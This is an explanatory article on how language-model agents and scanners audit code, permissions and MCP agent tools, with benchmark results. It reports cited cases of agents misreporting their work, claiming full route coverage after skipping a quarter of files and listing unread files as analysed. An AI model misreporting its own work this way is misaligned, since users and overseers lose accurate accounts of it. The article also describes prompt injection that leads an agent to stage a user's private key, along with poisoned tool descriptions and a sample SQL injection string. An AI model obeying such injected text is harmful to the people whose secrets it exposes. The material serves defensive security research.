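# How far language-model agents can automate security audits of code and permissions

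## What an audit of code and permissions has to decide

A security audit of code and permissions determines who can do what in a computer system and whether they should be able to. The auditor reads source code, configuration files and the lists of permissions that administrators have granted, and reports each apparent defect as a finding, which remains a claim until someone confirms it. Engineers do this by hand, with help from scanners, which are programs that search code for predefined patterns. Language-model agents can now do much of the reading. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a search, and receives the result, until it ends the task. The program around the model, called a scaffold, controls what the model reads, in what order, and what form its answer takes.

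Such an audit looks for broken access control, where a system lets somebody read, change or delete something they have no right to. Broken access control has headed the OWASP Top 10, a widely used ranking of web-application risks, since 2021 (Yang, Kang and colleagues, *Suspected Until Inspected*, 2026). *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from November 2025 at OpenReview, the platform on which many machine-learning conferences run peer review. The flaw exposed the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for more than 10,000 submissions, and people who obtained the data harassed reviewers and offered them bribes.

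### Principals, resources and guards

Much of the vocabulary is fifty years old. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) defined a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore the unit of accountability. In practice, a principal is the user, service or agent on whose behalf a request is made. A resource is whatever the request acts on, such as an invoice or an administrator's page.

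Authentication establishes who the principal is. Authorization decides whether that principal may act on the resource, which even a strong password check does not settle. People often confuse the two, partly because both are shortened to "auth". *CWE-862*, an entry in the catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by the non-profit MITRE, discourages the abbreviation because it could mean either.

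The policy is the intended answer to every authorization question. Duarte and colleagues write it as a relation, permitted(u, r), which is true when principal u may act on resource r. The policy exists even when nobody has written it down, which is often the case. A guard is a statement in code or configuration that is supposed to enforce the policy. Access control breaks when a guard is missing or enforces the wrong principal, resource, role or scope.

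Two old design rules describe good access control. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every resource. Least privilege requires every user and program to hold only the permissions that its job needs. A web application, for example, rarely needs to log in to its database as an administrator. Any permission beyond what the job needs is over-privilege, even if nobody has misused it.

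Yang and colleagues turn complete mediation into a test for code. When a request identifies a stored object, the program must run a check before the access takes effect, whichever path it follows. The check must be made for the authenticated caller and that specific object, end the request if it fails, and be strong enough for the operation. For example, permission to read an object is not enough to delete it. Checking only that the caller is logged in does not meet these requirements.

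A program that has its own authority can follow these rules to the letter and still do harm. A confused deputy is a program that somebody tricks into using its authority for a person who lacks it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the term with an account of an accident at the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler then wrote its debugging output over the billing data.

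Hardy's diagnosis shows why to audit code and permissions together: the flaw came from their combination and was in neither alone. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and it became wrong when someone gave the compiler the extra permission. Hardy says that foreseeing this would have required examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

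### Two routes behind one login check

A route is an address and method at which an application accepts requests, together with the code that handles them. Duarte and colleagues explain the central difficulty of auditing with two routes from one invoicing application. Both have the same guard, a line of code that rejects anyone who has not logged in. One route searches invoices by their memo text, and the other returns the invoice whose number appears in the address.

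The search route pastes the user's search text into a command in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. A user who types a quotation mark followed by more SQL can change the command, which is called SQL injection. MITRE's *CWE-89* gives a similar example, a query meant to return only the logged-in user's items with a given name. If an attacker enters `name' OR 'a'='a` as the name, the condition becomes true for every row, and the database returns everybody's items. The standard fix is to send the search text to the database separately, as a parameter, so that the database treats it only as a value to look for.

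The invoice route has a different defect. It takes an invoice number from the URL and returns the matching invoice. It checks that the caller is logged in but not that the invoice belongs to the caller's account, so anyone with an account can read any invoice by changing the number. The fix is to add a condition to the lookup requiring the invoice's account to match the caller's. Protection against injection does not prevent this defect. MITRE's *CWE-639* gives a similar example in which a query uses parameters correctly but still returns any invoice requested. The developer relied on the screen listing only the user's own invoices, but an attacker can request other invoices without using that screen.

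Now suppose that the same application served a firm in which all logged-in staff share all invoices. The route would be correct, without a single changed character. Take two users, Ana and Ben, with invoice 101 belonging to Ana and 102 to Ben:

| Request | What the code does | permitted(u, r) if invoices are private | permitted(u, r) if invoices are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana asks for 101 | returns it | true | true |
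| Ana asks for 102 | returns it | false | true |
| A visitor without a login asks for 101 | refuses | false | false |

The code also enforces a relation, "u is logged in". A violation is any pair of principal and resource that the code allows but the policy forbids. Ana's request for 102 is a violation if invoices are private, but no violation exists if they are shared. Whether the code has a defect therefore depends on the intended policy, and an auditor who sees only the lookup cannot tell which of the two applications they are reading.

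### The four steps of an audit

The comparison in that table is what an audit has to produce for a whole system, and it takes four steps.

1. List what can be called. For a web application this means every route, and the applications that Duarte and colleagues collected have a median of 220. An auditor cannot find a missing guard on a route that is not on the list.
2. Trace what guards each item. For the invoice route, the answer is a login check and nothing more. To be sure of the "nothing more", the auditor has to follow the request through every piece of code that handles it before the data leave.
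3. Establish what should be allowed. Here the auditor needs permitted(u, r), from a written policy, from the owners, or by inference from the code and its documentation.
4. Compare, and confirm. Where the guards let through something that the policy forbids, the auditor writes a finding, and someone then checks that the request in question really succeeds and really matters.

The same steps apply beyond web routes, to functions that an AI agent can invoke and actions that a cloud account lets an identity perform on stored data. An auditor can in principle complete the listing and tracing steps by reading enough of the system. Reading it is not enough to establish what should be allowed, because the code is evidence of what its owners wanted but is also what the audit is checking for errors.

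### Why scanners catch the injection and mostly miss the open invoice

A static analyzer scans code without running it. To find injection, it uses a rule that lists sources, the places where user input enters a program, and sinks, the operations that must not receive that input raw. It reports any path that input can take from a source to a sink without being made safe. A rule written once for a language and its libraries works for every application in that language, because no owner wants outsiders to be able to change the application's database commands. GCVE's *CWE 89*, a vulnerability database's copy of MITRE's entry, lists SQL injection among the weaknesses that static analysis can often detect.

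No rule of this kind fits the invoice route. An analyzer can recognise a number from the request going straight into a lookup, but this pattern is identical in the private and the shared application, so the rule has to report every such lookup or none. Even where invoices are private, that line alone does not show that a check is missing, since code elsewhere may already have restricted the caller to their own records. Duarte and colleagues note that saying a check is missing makes a claim about the whole application.

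Established analyzers such as CodeQL and Semgrep include some authorization rules, but these check whether a framework's usual guard is present, not whether it is the right guard for the object the route returns. Guards also take too many forms for a fixed list to cover. Yang and colleagues mention comparisons with an owner's identity, queries restricted to the caller's organisation, permission functions deep inside another service, annotations, and code that developers attach to the route from three files away.

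MITRE's ratings of automated static analysis for authorization flaws are not quite consistent. For missing authorization, CWE-862, MITRE rates it "Limited" because tools have difficulty with custom authorization schemes and raise false alarms about functions meant for everyone. For CWE-639, which covers the invoice flaw, MITRE rates it "High", although the entry says only that it can find "some instances" and describes tracing data from sources to sinks. The lower rating looks more accurate. Duarte and colleagues ran CodeQL and Semgrep on 30 publicly disclosed authorization flaws, half of them of the invoice kind, and neither tool reported any of them.

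An auditor can learn somewhat more by running the application. An automated tester can send requests from different accounts, or from no account, and record which ones succeed. According to MITRE, this may reveal many or all of the interfaces that require no authorization, but a person still has to judge whether the missing authorization breaks the business's rules. Language models offer a new way to make that judgement. A model can read the definition of the invoice table, where each invoice has an owning account, and infer that only the owner should see the invoice. This inference is often reasonable, but it can be wrong.

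### Scoring an auditor

Recall and precision measure how well an auditor performs, whether human or automated. Recall is the share of real defects that the auditor reports, and precision is the share of the auditor's findings that are real defects. An auditor can easily raise recall at the expense of precision by reporting everything, or raise precision at the expense of recall by reporting only the most blatant flaw, which is probably real.

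An auditor who does not understand the code can still score well on both numbers. This is harder in a paired test. For each flaw, the examiner tests the auditor on the vulnerable code and on the same code after its repair, and gives credit only if the auditor flags the vulnerable version and not the repaired one. The score is the fraction of pairs for which both answers are right.

Suppose three auditors review ten routes like the invoice route, each with a vulnerable and a repaired version. The first flags six of the vulnerable versions and mistakenly flags the repaired version of one of those six routes. The second flags every version. The third tosses a coin for each version, and the table gives its average result.

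| Auditor | Vulnerable versions flagged | Repaired versions flagged | Recall | Precision | Paired score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the code | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Flags everything | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

On pairs of vulnerable and repaired code, an auditor that flags everything has perfect recall and a precision of one half, even though it cannot tell the two versions apart. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) compares the paired score with F1, a common average of precision and recall, and finds F1 higher by 0.29 to 0.59 across 42 combinations. A coin toss earns a paired score of 0.25, so a score must be well above that to mean much. The best model in *SBVUL* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 5.5, got 42% of its pairs of single functions right.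 An auditor can also flag the right version for the wrong reason, so *MetaVul* (2026) adds a stricter measure for correctly flagged functions, which requires the right class of weakness and at least one of the right lines.

Nobody knows every defect in a real application, so recall can only be measured against known defects. Duarte and colleagues test each of 30 disclosed flaws on two versions of the code, one from when the flaw was live and one from after the fix, and ask only about that flaw. Their system, which directs agents through an application route by route, caught 19 of the 30, and 17 of those still counted under the paired test. The fixed versions may well contain other, undisclosed flaws, so a finding about anything else earns neither credit nor penalty. Measuring precision therefore requires a separate check, in which a reviewer goes back to the code behind each finding.

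## Listing an application's routes and checking each one

The invoicing example has two routes, but the real applications that Duarte and colleagues collected have between 17 and 999. These routes are scattered through a median of 151,000 lines of server code, only a small part of which handles requests. An agent told to look for access-control flaws in such a repository chooses which parts to read and doesn't list the ones it skipped.

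An agent's own account of what it read is a poor substitute for a list of the application's routes. In one security audit in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), an agent opened 75 of 100 files, told the user that its review covered every route, and never mentioned the other 25 files. *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) reports that in 10 of 47 audits, the agent listed files as analysed that it had neither read nor searched.

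Duarte and colleagues therefore separate listing routes from judging them. Their scaffold, ABSENTIA, lists every route it can find, then gives them to agents one at a time. The scaffold works from source code alone. The agents can read files, search them and look up what each file imports, but they cannot run the application or change it.

### Building the list

Every web framework, a library that supplies the basic code for receiving requests, has its own way of declaring a route. Programmers then add their own helpers, so search patterns that find every route in one application may find none in another. ABSENTIA has agents write new patterns each time.

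The first agent profiles the application. It looks through the directories, reads the files that list the libraries the application depends on, and checks which of those libraries the code imports. For Indico, a conference-management application, it reports Python, the Flask framework, two kinds of database, the library that queries them and the library that logs users in. It also has to work out how the application decides who may see which records, for example by ownership, ranked roles or both. The framework does not determine this, and later agents need to know it to judge whether a route should return the record that a request names.

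Two more agents then read the routing and handler files independently. Each reports which expressions in the codebase declare a route, read a value from the request, query the database and identify the caller. In Indico, for example, `_bp.add_url_rule` declares a route and `session.user` identifies the caller. The agents run at different temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is), and ABSENTIA keeps everything either one reports. It uses two agents because no later stage can recover a route that both miss.

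An ordinary search program, without a model, applies the patterns to the code. A pattern that matches one declaration also matches all others of the same form, which helps with large applications such as Indico, whose 999 routes are the most in the benchmark. ABSENTIA then drops duplicates and false matches and works out the address and method of each route. A declaration that accepts several methods, such as reading and deleting, becomes several routes.

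The result is a graph that links each route to the function that serves it, the request values that function reads, the authorization checks that the application declares, and sensitive operations such as database queries. Each entry gives its file and line number. For a route that returns a support ticket, the graph might show a ticket number from the address, a call that requires a session, and a lookup by ticket number. This pattern resembles the invoice flaw, but ABSENTIA only records it at this stage. Yang and colleagues also have a model list the endpoints, in two passes, and drop any name that does not match a function in the code. This check removes invented endpoints, but it cannot find ones the model missed.

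### Trying to break each guarantee

In the next stage, each agent receives one route and the graph's record of it. The agent reads the route's handler and follows its calls until it finds where the code uses each input and where each part of the response comes from. The amount of code it has to read therefore depends on the route and hardly at all on the size of the application.

The agent then follows a fixed procedure that Duarte and colleagues call invariant falsification, an invariant being a property that should always hold. For the invoices of Ana and Ben it would go like this:

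1. State what the route must guarantee. Each invoice in the database has an owning account, so the agent infers that the route should return an invoice only to that account.
2. Find the code that enforces the guarantee. The route requires a login and looks up the invoice by its number. Neither step restricts the lookup to the caller's account.
3. Describe a request that the application would accept and the guarantee forbids. Ana logs in, asks for invoice 102 and receives Ben's invoice.

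If the code enforces the guarantee, the agent reports nothing. Otherwise it has to name the guarantee, the relevant lines, the request, the conditions under which the request works and the effect that would demonstrate the violation. It can't report a mere suspicion. But a finding that meets these requirements can still be a false alarm if the guarantee is wrong, as the finding about Ana would be if the firm's staff share all invoices.

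Some flaws depend on two routes. For example, one route might store an uploaded file under a name the user chooses, and another might serve stored files without checking what they are. Each is minor alone, but together they let a user decide what the application sends to other people. Agents therefore also note behaviour that would become dangerous if another route behaved in a particular way. A last stage pairs notes and findings that concern the same file and has an agent read both routes. This stage reported 42 combinations over the 30 benchmark runs, and a checking model confirmed about half of the 13 in its sample.

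### The benchmark of thirty advisories

The benchmark, BAC-Bench, consists of 30 advisories (public notices that disclose a flaw) from 25 open-source projects. Of these, 18 concern Python code and 12 concern JavaScript or TypeScript. Fifteen of the flaws are of the invoice kind, ten are operations that check no entitlement at all, and five belong to other authorization categories. A security researcher compared every case with its advisory and its fix, and corrected the record where it did not match the code.

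All the advisories date from July 2025 or later, which reduces the chance that the model reports a flaw because its training data described it, rather than by finding it. ABSENTIA runs on MiniMax-2.5, a model with public weights, so that a firm can keep its code on its own machines. The model's developer gives a training cutoff of June 2025 for this family of models but not for MiniMax-2.5 specifically, so a small risk remains that some flaws were in the training data.

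Scoring is difficult because a scanner reports a file and a line, while an agent may write a paragraph of reasoning. A finding must first point to the affected files or route. Of Semgrep's 6,398 findings on the vulnerable versions, 66 pass this filter. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then compares each remaining finding with a description of the flaw, with no indication of which tool produced the finding. One of the paper's researchers repeated 85 of these judgements blind and agreed with the model on 81.

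### What one agent per route adds

ABSENTIA found 19 of the 30 flaws, but two of those fail the paired test because it reported them again in the repaired code. CodeQL and Semgrep both scanned the code that held each flaw, but missed all 30. Duarte and colleagues also ran an agent with the same model on the same repositories, but gave it no list of routes and no procedure, and it found 3 of the flaws.

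That agent stopped searching much too early. It used an average of 59 of its 200 available turns, a turn being roughly one action and its result. It declared the audit finished in 24 of the 30 runs, and in the other six it filled its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The agent could recognise a flaw when it looked at the relevant code. It produced only about six findings per application, but a checking model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and confirmed 73.6% of them.

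An intermediate version shows which part of the scaffold accounts for the difference. It gives each route to a separate agent but asks the agent only for a type of weakness and a reason, not for the guarantee, the code that enforces it or a request that violates it.

| Configuration | Flaws found | Reports per application | Share confirmed by the checking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured agent | 3 of 30 | 6 | 73.6% |
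| One agent per route | 18 of 30 | 119 | 40.5% |
| One agent per route, with falsification | 19 of 30 | 77 | 50.8% |

Nearly all the recall comes from giving each route its own agent. The nineteenth flaw is weak evidence of any further improvement, since two runs of the same system can easily differ by one. The configurations use unequal amounts of compute, since an agent that stops after 59 turns uses far less than a couple of hundred agents with a route each. But in most runs the unstructured agent stopped before reaching its turn limit, so a higher limit would hardly have helped it.

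The falsification step is harder to assess. It cut the average number of reports a reviewer has to read by about a third, from 119 to 77. It also raised precision by about ten percentage points, as measured by the checking model. To test this, a security reviewer judged 100 of the same findings without seeing the model's answers. The reviewer and the model both classed 73 of them as claims about authorization. Of these, the reviewer confirmed 42% from the full system and 43% from the version without falsification, while the model confirmed 50% and 43%. Duarte and colleagues concede that the human check does not reproduce the gain in precision, so that gain should count as unproven.

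If the reviewer's rates are right, the filter also discards sound findings. The 119 reports before filtering contain about 51 sound findings (43%), and the 77 that remain contain about 32 (42%). The checking model's own figures give a smaller fall, from 48 to 39. These numbers are rough because the sample is small and several reports may describe the same defect, but a filter that leaves precision unchanged must discard the same proportion of sound and unsound findings. Recall of the disclosed flaws stayed level.

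The shorter list of findings is still long, and a reviewer has to read roughly two for each one that is correct. ABSENTIA's confidence ratings don't help the reviewer decide which to read first, because most of the findings get the highest rating.

### The eleven missed flaws

Three of the 11 missed flaws never reached an agent because no search pattern matched the route. They come from three frameworks and have no common cause. In the other eight cases, an agent received the right route but did not report the flaw.

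Misreading routes accounts for more of the loss than leaving them off the list, but a missing route is harder for a reviewer to catch. A reviewer can go back to a route that an agent read and cleared, whereas a route missing from the graph doesn't appear in anything the reviewer sees, so nothing prompts anyone to look for it.

Duarte and colleagues tried Claude Sonnet 5, a more capable model, on both problems. When it repeated the listing, it missed the same three routes. For the reading, it worked from the lists MiniMax-2.5 had already made and reported 22 of the 27 listed flaws, compared with 19 for MiniMax-2.5. It found four that the weaker model had missed, but missed one that model had found. The improvement is plausible, but it is no larger than the difference between repeated runs of one configuration.

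A stronger reader made a much clearer difference on injection. The OWASP Benchmark for Python is an artificial application with labelled flaws and labelled safe code, which makes it possible to count false alarms exactly. There, replacing MiniMax-2.5 with Sonnet 5 raised the average share of injection flaws that ABSENTIA reported from 85% to 95% and cut the share of safe cases it flagged from 42% to 14%, at 6.2 times the cost. Much of the noise in that test evidently came from the model. It would be rash to expect the same gain on authorization, where the agent also has to guess the policy. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026), which had models fix 46 such flaws, found that inferring the intended policy was the most common point of failure. (Its benchmark is, confusingly, also called BAC-Bench.)

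An agent can also read a file in full and miss what is wrong with it. The agent that left 25 files unopened had read all four files where the experimenters had planted defects, but it still missed two of the four.

### Repeating a run, and paying for it

Because models' answers vary between runs, Duarte and colleagues repeated the audit five times on each of the eight benchmark cases with fewer than 100 routes. ABSENTIA found four of the eight flaws every time and missed two every time. It found one of the remaining two in four runs and the other in three.

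From those counts, the average recall of a single run is (4 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 8, or 0.68. Recall across the five runs is 6 / 8, or 0.75, if a flaw counts when any run finds it, and 4 / 8, or 0.50, if every run must find it. A team that pooled the results of several runs would find slightly more flaws than with one run, but would probably still miss the two that ABSENTIA missed every time. The 22 cases with larger applications had one run each, so nobody knows whether results are as consistent for an application with 600 routes.

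The median cost of a full audit is $44, and costs range from $2 to $316. The agents that read individual routes cost about 20 cents each and make up 95% of the median bill, so the number of routes largely determines the price. CodeQL and Semgrep cost nothing per run.

A team that audits its code after every change may not need to recheck every route. ABSENTIA keeps its earlier verdict on a route if neither the files behind that route nor the files they import have changed. In the median case, it could reuse 37% of the verdicts. It could reuse at least 70% in nine cases, but none in eight others, because the change touched a file on which most routes depend. To check that old verdicts do not hide new flaws, the researchers audited the repaired version first and then treated the vulnerable version as the later change. ABSENTIA reported 21 of the 30 flaws, so reusing verdicts did no visible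 harm.

### Whether the result holds elsewhere

With only 30 cases, a conventional 95% interval around the recall of 19 out of 30 (63%) runs from roughly 46% to 78%, and even that range assumes the cases are independent, although eight of them come from just three projects. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 3 and 19, but recall on other applications could be well above or below 63%.

A larger experiment on ordinary bugs provides better evidence that coverage matters. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 repositories fixed over 18 months, and asked agents to find them in the code as it stood at the start of that period. A single session over a whole repository found less than 1% of them. When each session instead received a small group of files to audit, with an equally minimal prompt, the same models found 5% to 6%. Adding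 the text of the files, a map of which functions call which, and a description of the project raised that to just under 8%. Recall remained very low, but dividing up the repository accounted for most of the improvement, as it did for ABSENTIA.

The other doubt is that a better model might need less direction. Duarte and colleagues ran their unstructured agent on nothing stronger than MiniMax-2.5, a mid-range model. The company that makes the Semgrep scanner published figures on this in *3.5x more true positives* (2026), for its commercial product Semgrep Multimodal. In that product, conventional program analysis lists the endpoints and passes them to Claude Opus 4.8 one at a time. The model found 43.5% of the known vulnerabilities this way, compared with 12.6% when it received only a carefully tuned prompt. Precision was about 70% either way.

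| Test | Model | Recall with the whole repository at once | Recall with the work divided up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duarte and colleagues, authorization flaws | MiniMax-2.5 | 10% | 60% |
| Paina and colleagues, ordinary bugs | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| Paina and colleagues, ordinary bugs | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.6% | 5.3% |
| Semgrep, vulnerabilities | Claude Opus 4.8 | 12.6% | 43.5% |

The last row deserves the least weight because Semgrep tested its own product on its own test set. Semgrep says its advantage was once seven- or eightfold and shrank after its engineers improved the prompt they were comparing against, so the size of the effect clearly depends on how much work goes into the baseline. The company also tested Claude Security, Anthropic's own scaffold around Opus 4.8. Its recall was 12.2%, no higher than with the prompt alone, so adding a scaffold evidently does not raise recall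 by itself.

In a later comparison, Semgrep (2026) used 275 labelled locations in four repositories, all involving flaws like the invoice one. Claude Security with Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, had a precision of 80.1% but a recall of only 13.9%, compared with 57.5% and 59.9% for Semgrep's own product. Because the scaffolds differ as well as the models, the comparison cannot isolate Mythos's contribution. Still, the unstructured agent on MiniMax-2.5 also produced a short list of mostly correct findings. Agents do much better when somebody has already chosen the endpoint. Yang and colleagues found that two general coding agents, when given the endpoint, told the vulnerable version from the repaired one in 79.6% and 74.3% of pairs.

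None of these figures covers flaws that arise only from a combination of routes. Every advisory in the benchmark concerns a flaw in a single handler, so the stage that looks for combinations contributes nothing to ABSENTIA's recall. The 13 sampled combinations are the only evidence of how well that stage works.

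## Listing the tools an AI agent can call and what they can do

An auditor of an AI agent starts with its tools, much as an auditor of a web application starts with its routes. A tool is a function that the agent can call, for example to read a file or send a message. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that separate programs, called servers, use to offer tools to agents. An MCP server lists its tools on request, so listing tools is easier than listing routes. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and the parameters that the tool accepts. The model chooses tools from this list without access to their code.

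A list of an agent's tools leaves out most of what makes a tool dangerous. An auditor also needs to know what each tool's code does, what credentials and permissions that code runs with, and whether the agent's configuration allows a call, denies it or requires the user's approval.

### Four records of one tool

Anthropic publishes an MCP server for Git, a program that tracks changes to a project's files. One of its tools, `git_add`, stages files, which means that it marks them for inclusion in the next saved version. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, describe a flaw in an earlier version of this tool. An auditor would have found the following:

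| Part of the inventory | Entry for `git_add` |
|---|---|
| Advertised list | Stages the named files in a repository |
| Code | Passes the names to a Git library without checking that the files are inside the repository |
| Credentials and permissions | Those of the user who started the server, including access to private keys elsewhere on the disk |
| Configuration | Typically asks the user to approve the call |

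Each entry looks acceptable alone, but together they let an attacker who controls text the agent reads, such as a web page, make the agent stage the user's private key. The user sees a request to stage a file and approves it. The server's maintainers have since fixed the flaw by staging files through Git's command-line program, which rejects files outside the repository.

The four records can disagree because they come from different sources at different times. A developer writes the description and the code, and may change one without the other. The operating system gives the server the permissions of whoever starts it, regardless of what the developer intended. The user or an administrator writes the configuration, often after reading only the description.

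Approving a tool call lets it go ahead but does not restrict what the MCP server can access while carrying it out. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) contrasts this with Android and iOS, which isolate apps from each other and check their permissions as they run.

A rule that denies an action can also apply to only one tool. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three widely used coding agents and found that access checks belong to individual tools, so an agent that cannot write a file with one tool may still write it with another. An auditor who finds a rule against writing files therefore has to check every tool that can write one, including any that runs commands. The inventory must also cover sub-agents, the helpers that an agent starts for part of a task, because they inherit its permissions.

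### Tools that the source does not show

To match a tool with its code, the auditor has to find where the program registers it. Developers register tools in many ways, and *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) reports that static analyzers often miss MCP tools as a result. The commercial scanner Snyk Code, for example, mainly recognises the simplest kind of declaration.

Better search patterns would still miss tools that exist only while the system runs. A server can build its tool list at startup from a configuration file, a folder of plug-ins or another service's reply, and MCP allows it to change the list during a session. The source then contains the code that registers tools but not their names or what they do. The choice of servers is also stored in settings on the user's machine, outside any one server's code. *Exposed by Design* (2026) adds that source code and registry entries cannot show how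 an operator has configured a deployed server or which access controls it enforces.

An auditor can start the server and request its list of tools. The list covers only one configuration at one moment, so the auditor has to request it again after any change. Some servers also fail to start. When Huang, Tang and colleagues tried to start 7,222 servers, 86% of those written in Python started, but only 24% of those in Go and 12% of those in Rust did. The list contains no code, so the auditor also needs the source, and should investigate any tool that appears in only one of the two.

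### Scanners with fixed rules

Three scanners from 2026 automate parts of this inventory, and none uses a language model. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, March 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, which looks for risky capabilities in MCP servers. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, March 2026) presents a scanner of the same name that reads an agent's code together with its configuration files. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, June 2026) presents ClawAudit, which checks the program that runs an agent's tools.

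| Scanner | Test set | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| mcp-sec-audit, rules | 491 samples of tool poisoning | 367 (74.7%) | Not measured |
| mcp-sec-audit, rules | 9 deliberately vulnerable servers | 2 | Not measured |
| mcp-sec-audit, sandbox | The same 9 servers | 9 | Not measured |
| Agent Audit | 42 flaws in 22 samples | 40 (95.2%) | 6 of 46 findings |
| ClawAudit with Semgrep | 217 advisories | 145 (66.8%) | 22 of 25 findings sampled from a separate scan |
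| ClawAudit with CodeQL | 217 advisories | 163 (75.1%) | 22 of 25 findings sampled from a separate scan |

The **mcp-sec-audit** scanner uses a rulebook that groups keywords and search patterns by capability. If the code contains `subprocess.run`, the scanner reports that the server can execute commands. It applies similar rules to the tools' names and descriptions, then adds up a weighted risk score. The first test in the table used poisoned tools, in which an attacker has hidden instructions for the model. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard also give a detection rate of 100%, but only for samples that contain an indicator the rules look for.

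In the sandbox run, which does not depend on keywords, the scanner starts the server in an isolated container and calls its tools with malicious arguments, such as shell commands and paths that lead out of the permitted folder. Meanwhile, a monitor in the kernel records the files the server opens, its network connections and its system calls (requests to the operating system). The sandbox run works for any programming language, whereas the rules read only Python and one metadata format. Seven of the nine vulnerable servers are in JavaScript, and the rules missed all seven.

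The sandbox's nine-out-of-nine result is weak evidence because the test included no harmless servers that it could have flagged by mistake. Five of the seven JavaScript servers also received the same risk score, although their flaws ranged from outdated packages to a misleading name. The score probably reflects the servers' shared behaviour more than their individual flaws.

The scanner also cannot determine whether a capability is over-privilege, because it has no information about what a server needs. In one of the paper's usage examples, a developer scans a server meant to read financial reports, and the scanner rates its ability to read files as a high risk. That ability belongs in an inventory, but the server needs it to do its job.

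**Agent Audit** is a scanner with 57 rules. In Python code, it follows input from a tool's parameters to dangerous operations, such as executing text as code. It assigns higher confidence to a finding if the code belongs to a tool, because the model may supply the input. It also parses nine formats of MCP configuration file, so it can report a setting that lets a server write anywhere on the disk. General scanners such as Semgrep treat those files as plain data.

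A separate command, `inspect`, connects to a running server and lists its tools without calling any of them. It searches the tool descriptions for instructions aimed at the model. It also compares tool names across servers, since an agent might call a malicious tool whose name closely resembles that of a legitimate one.

Agent Audit found 95% of the 42 flaws, but the team that wrote its rules also assembled the set of flaws. More than half of them involve MCP configuration or exposed credentials, which the rules specifically target. Semgrep found 10 of the 42, with no false alarms. Agent Audit raised six false alarms, all from configuration rules that flagged safe settings. It also fails to track input that passes from one function to another, which is common in larger programs.

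**ClawAudit.** OpenClaw is an agent that people install on their own computers, where it can use the shell, files, browser and stored passwords. All its tools depend on shared code that loads them, passes their arguments and checks permissions. A fault in this code can make the configuration meaningless. For example, if the program runs a new tool's setup code before it checks permission, a setting that requires the user's approval takes effect too late.

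Zhang, Li and colleagues studied 229 OpenClaw advisories published before April 2026, then wrote 47 rules for Semgrep and 30 for CodeQL. They tested the rules once on 217 later advisories, a fairer test than Agent Audit's. Without the new rules, Semgrep found 21.7% of the later flaws and CodeQL found 13.8%.

The scoring is generous, though, because a flaw counts as found if any rule reports anything in a file that the fix later changed. The scanners received only those files, and the test included no repaired versions to check for false alarms. When the researchers scanned the whole program of more than 16,000 files, each version of ClawAudit produced at least about 3,500 findings. A reviewer checked 25 from each version and confirmed three of each 25, or 12%.

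Even 12% may be too high for the full set, because the researchers spread their sample across the different rules and all six confirmed findings came from narrow ones. The broad rules produce the most findings but produced none of the confirmed ones. ClawAudit also did poorly on flaws that depend on what the developers intended. For example, when the flaw was a missing entry in a list of forbidden values, it found 6 of 16 with Semgrep and 8 of 16 with CodeQL.

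### Comparing descriptions with code

Fixed rules are poorly suited to checking whether an English description matches a function's code. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to make this check on 2,214 MCP servers written in Python.

They define a mismatch by two conditions, either of which is enough:

- The function that the description claims differs from the function that the code performs (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act).
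- The code has effects that the description does not disclose (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim).

The first condition covers tools that do more than described, less than described, or something else, as well as descriptions too vague to show what the tool does. The second covers undisclosed changes to files or settings, heavy use of resources, and data sent elsewhere. In one real case, a trading tool was described as requiring the user to confirm each order, but its code submitted orders directly. Another tool was described as converting PDF files locally, but it uploaded them to an outside service.

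A conventional program first finds each tool's description and main function, follows calls to other functions in the project up to three levels deep, and picks out sensitive operations such as network requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compares the description with this code in two separate prompts, one to check whether they are consistent and one to check whether they are inconsistent. If the two judgments conflict, the model weighs both explanations in a third prompt and decides.

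The wording of the prompt made a large difference. On 400 hand-labelled tools, the first prompt alone found 47% of the mismatches. The second found all of them, but a fifth of the tools it flagged were false positives. The full procedure reached 96% precision and 97% recall, and needed the third prompt for 153 of the 400 tools.

Of 19,200 tools, 17,030 had both a description and code to compare, and the other 2,170 had no description. The model found a mismatch between description and code in 1,907 tools, which is 11.2% of those it could compare and 9.9% of the total. Of the servers, 775 (35%) had at least one mismatched tool. The most common problem, at 35% of mismatches, was a description that claimed more than the code could do. About a quarter of mismatches involved undisclosed effects, which bear most directly on permissions.

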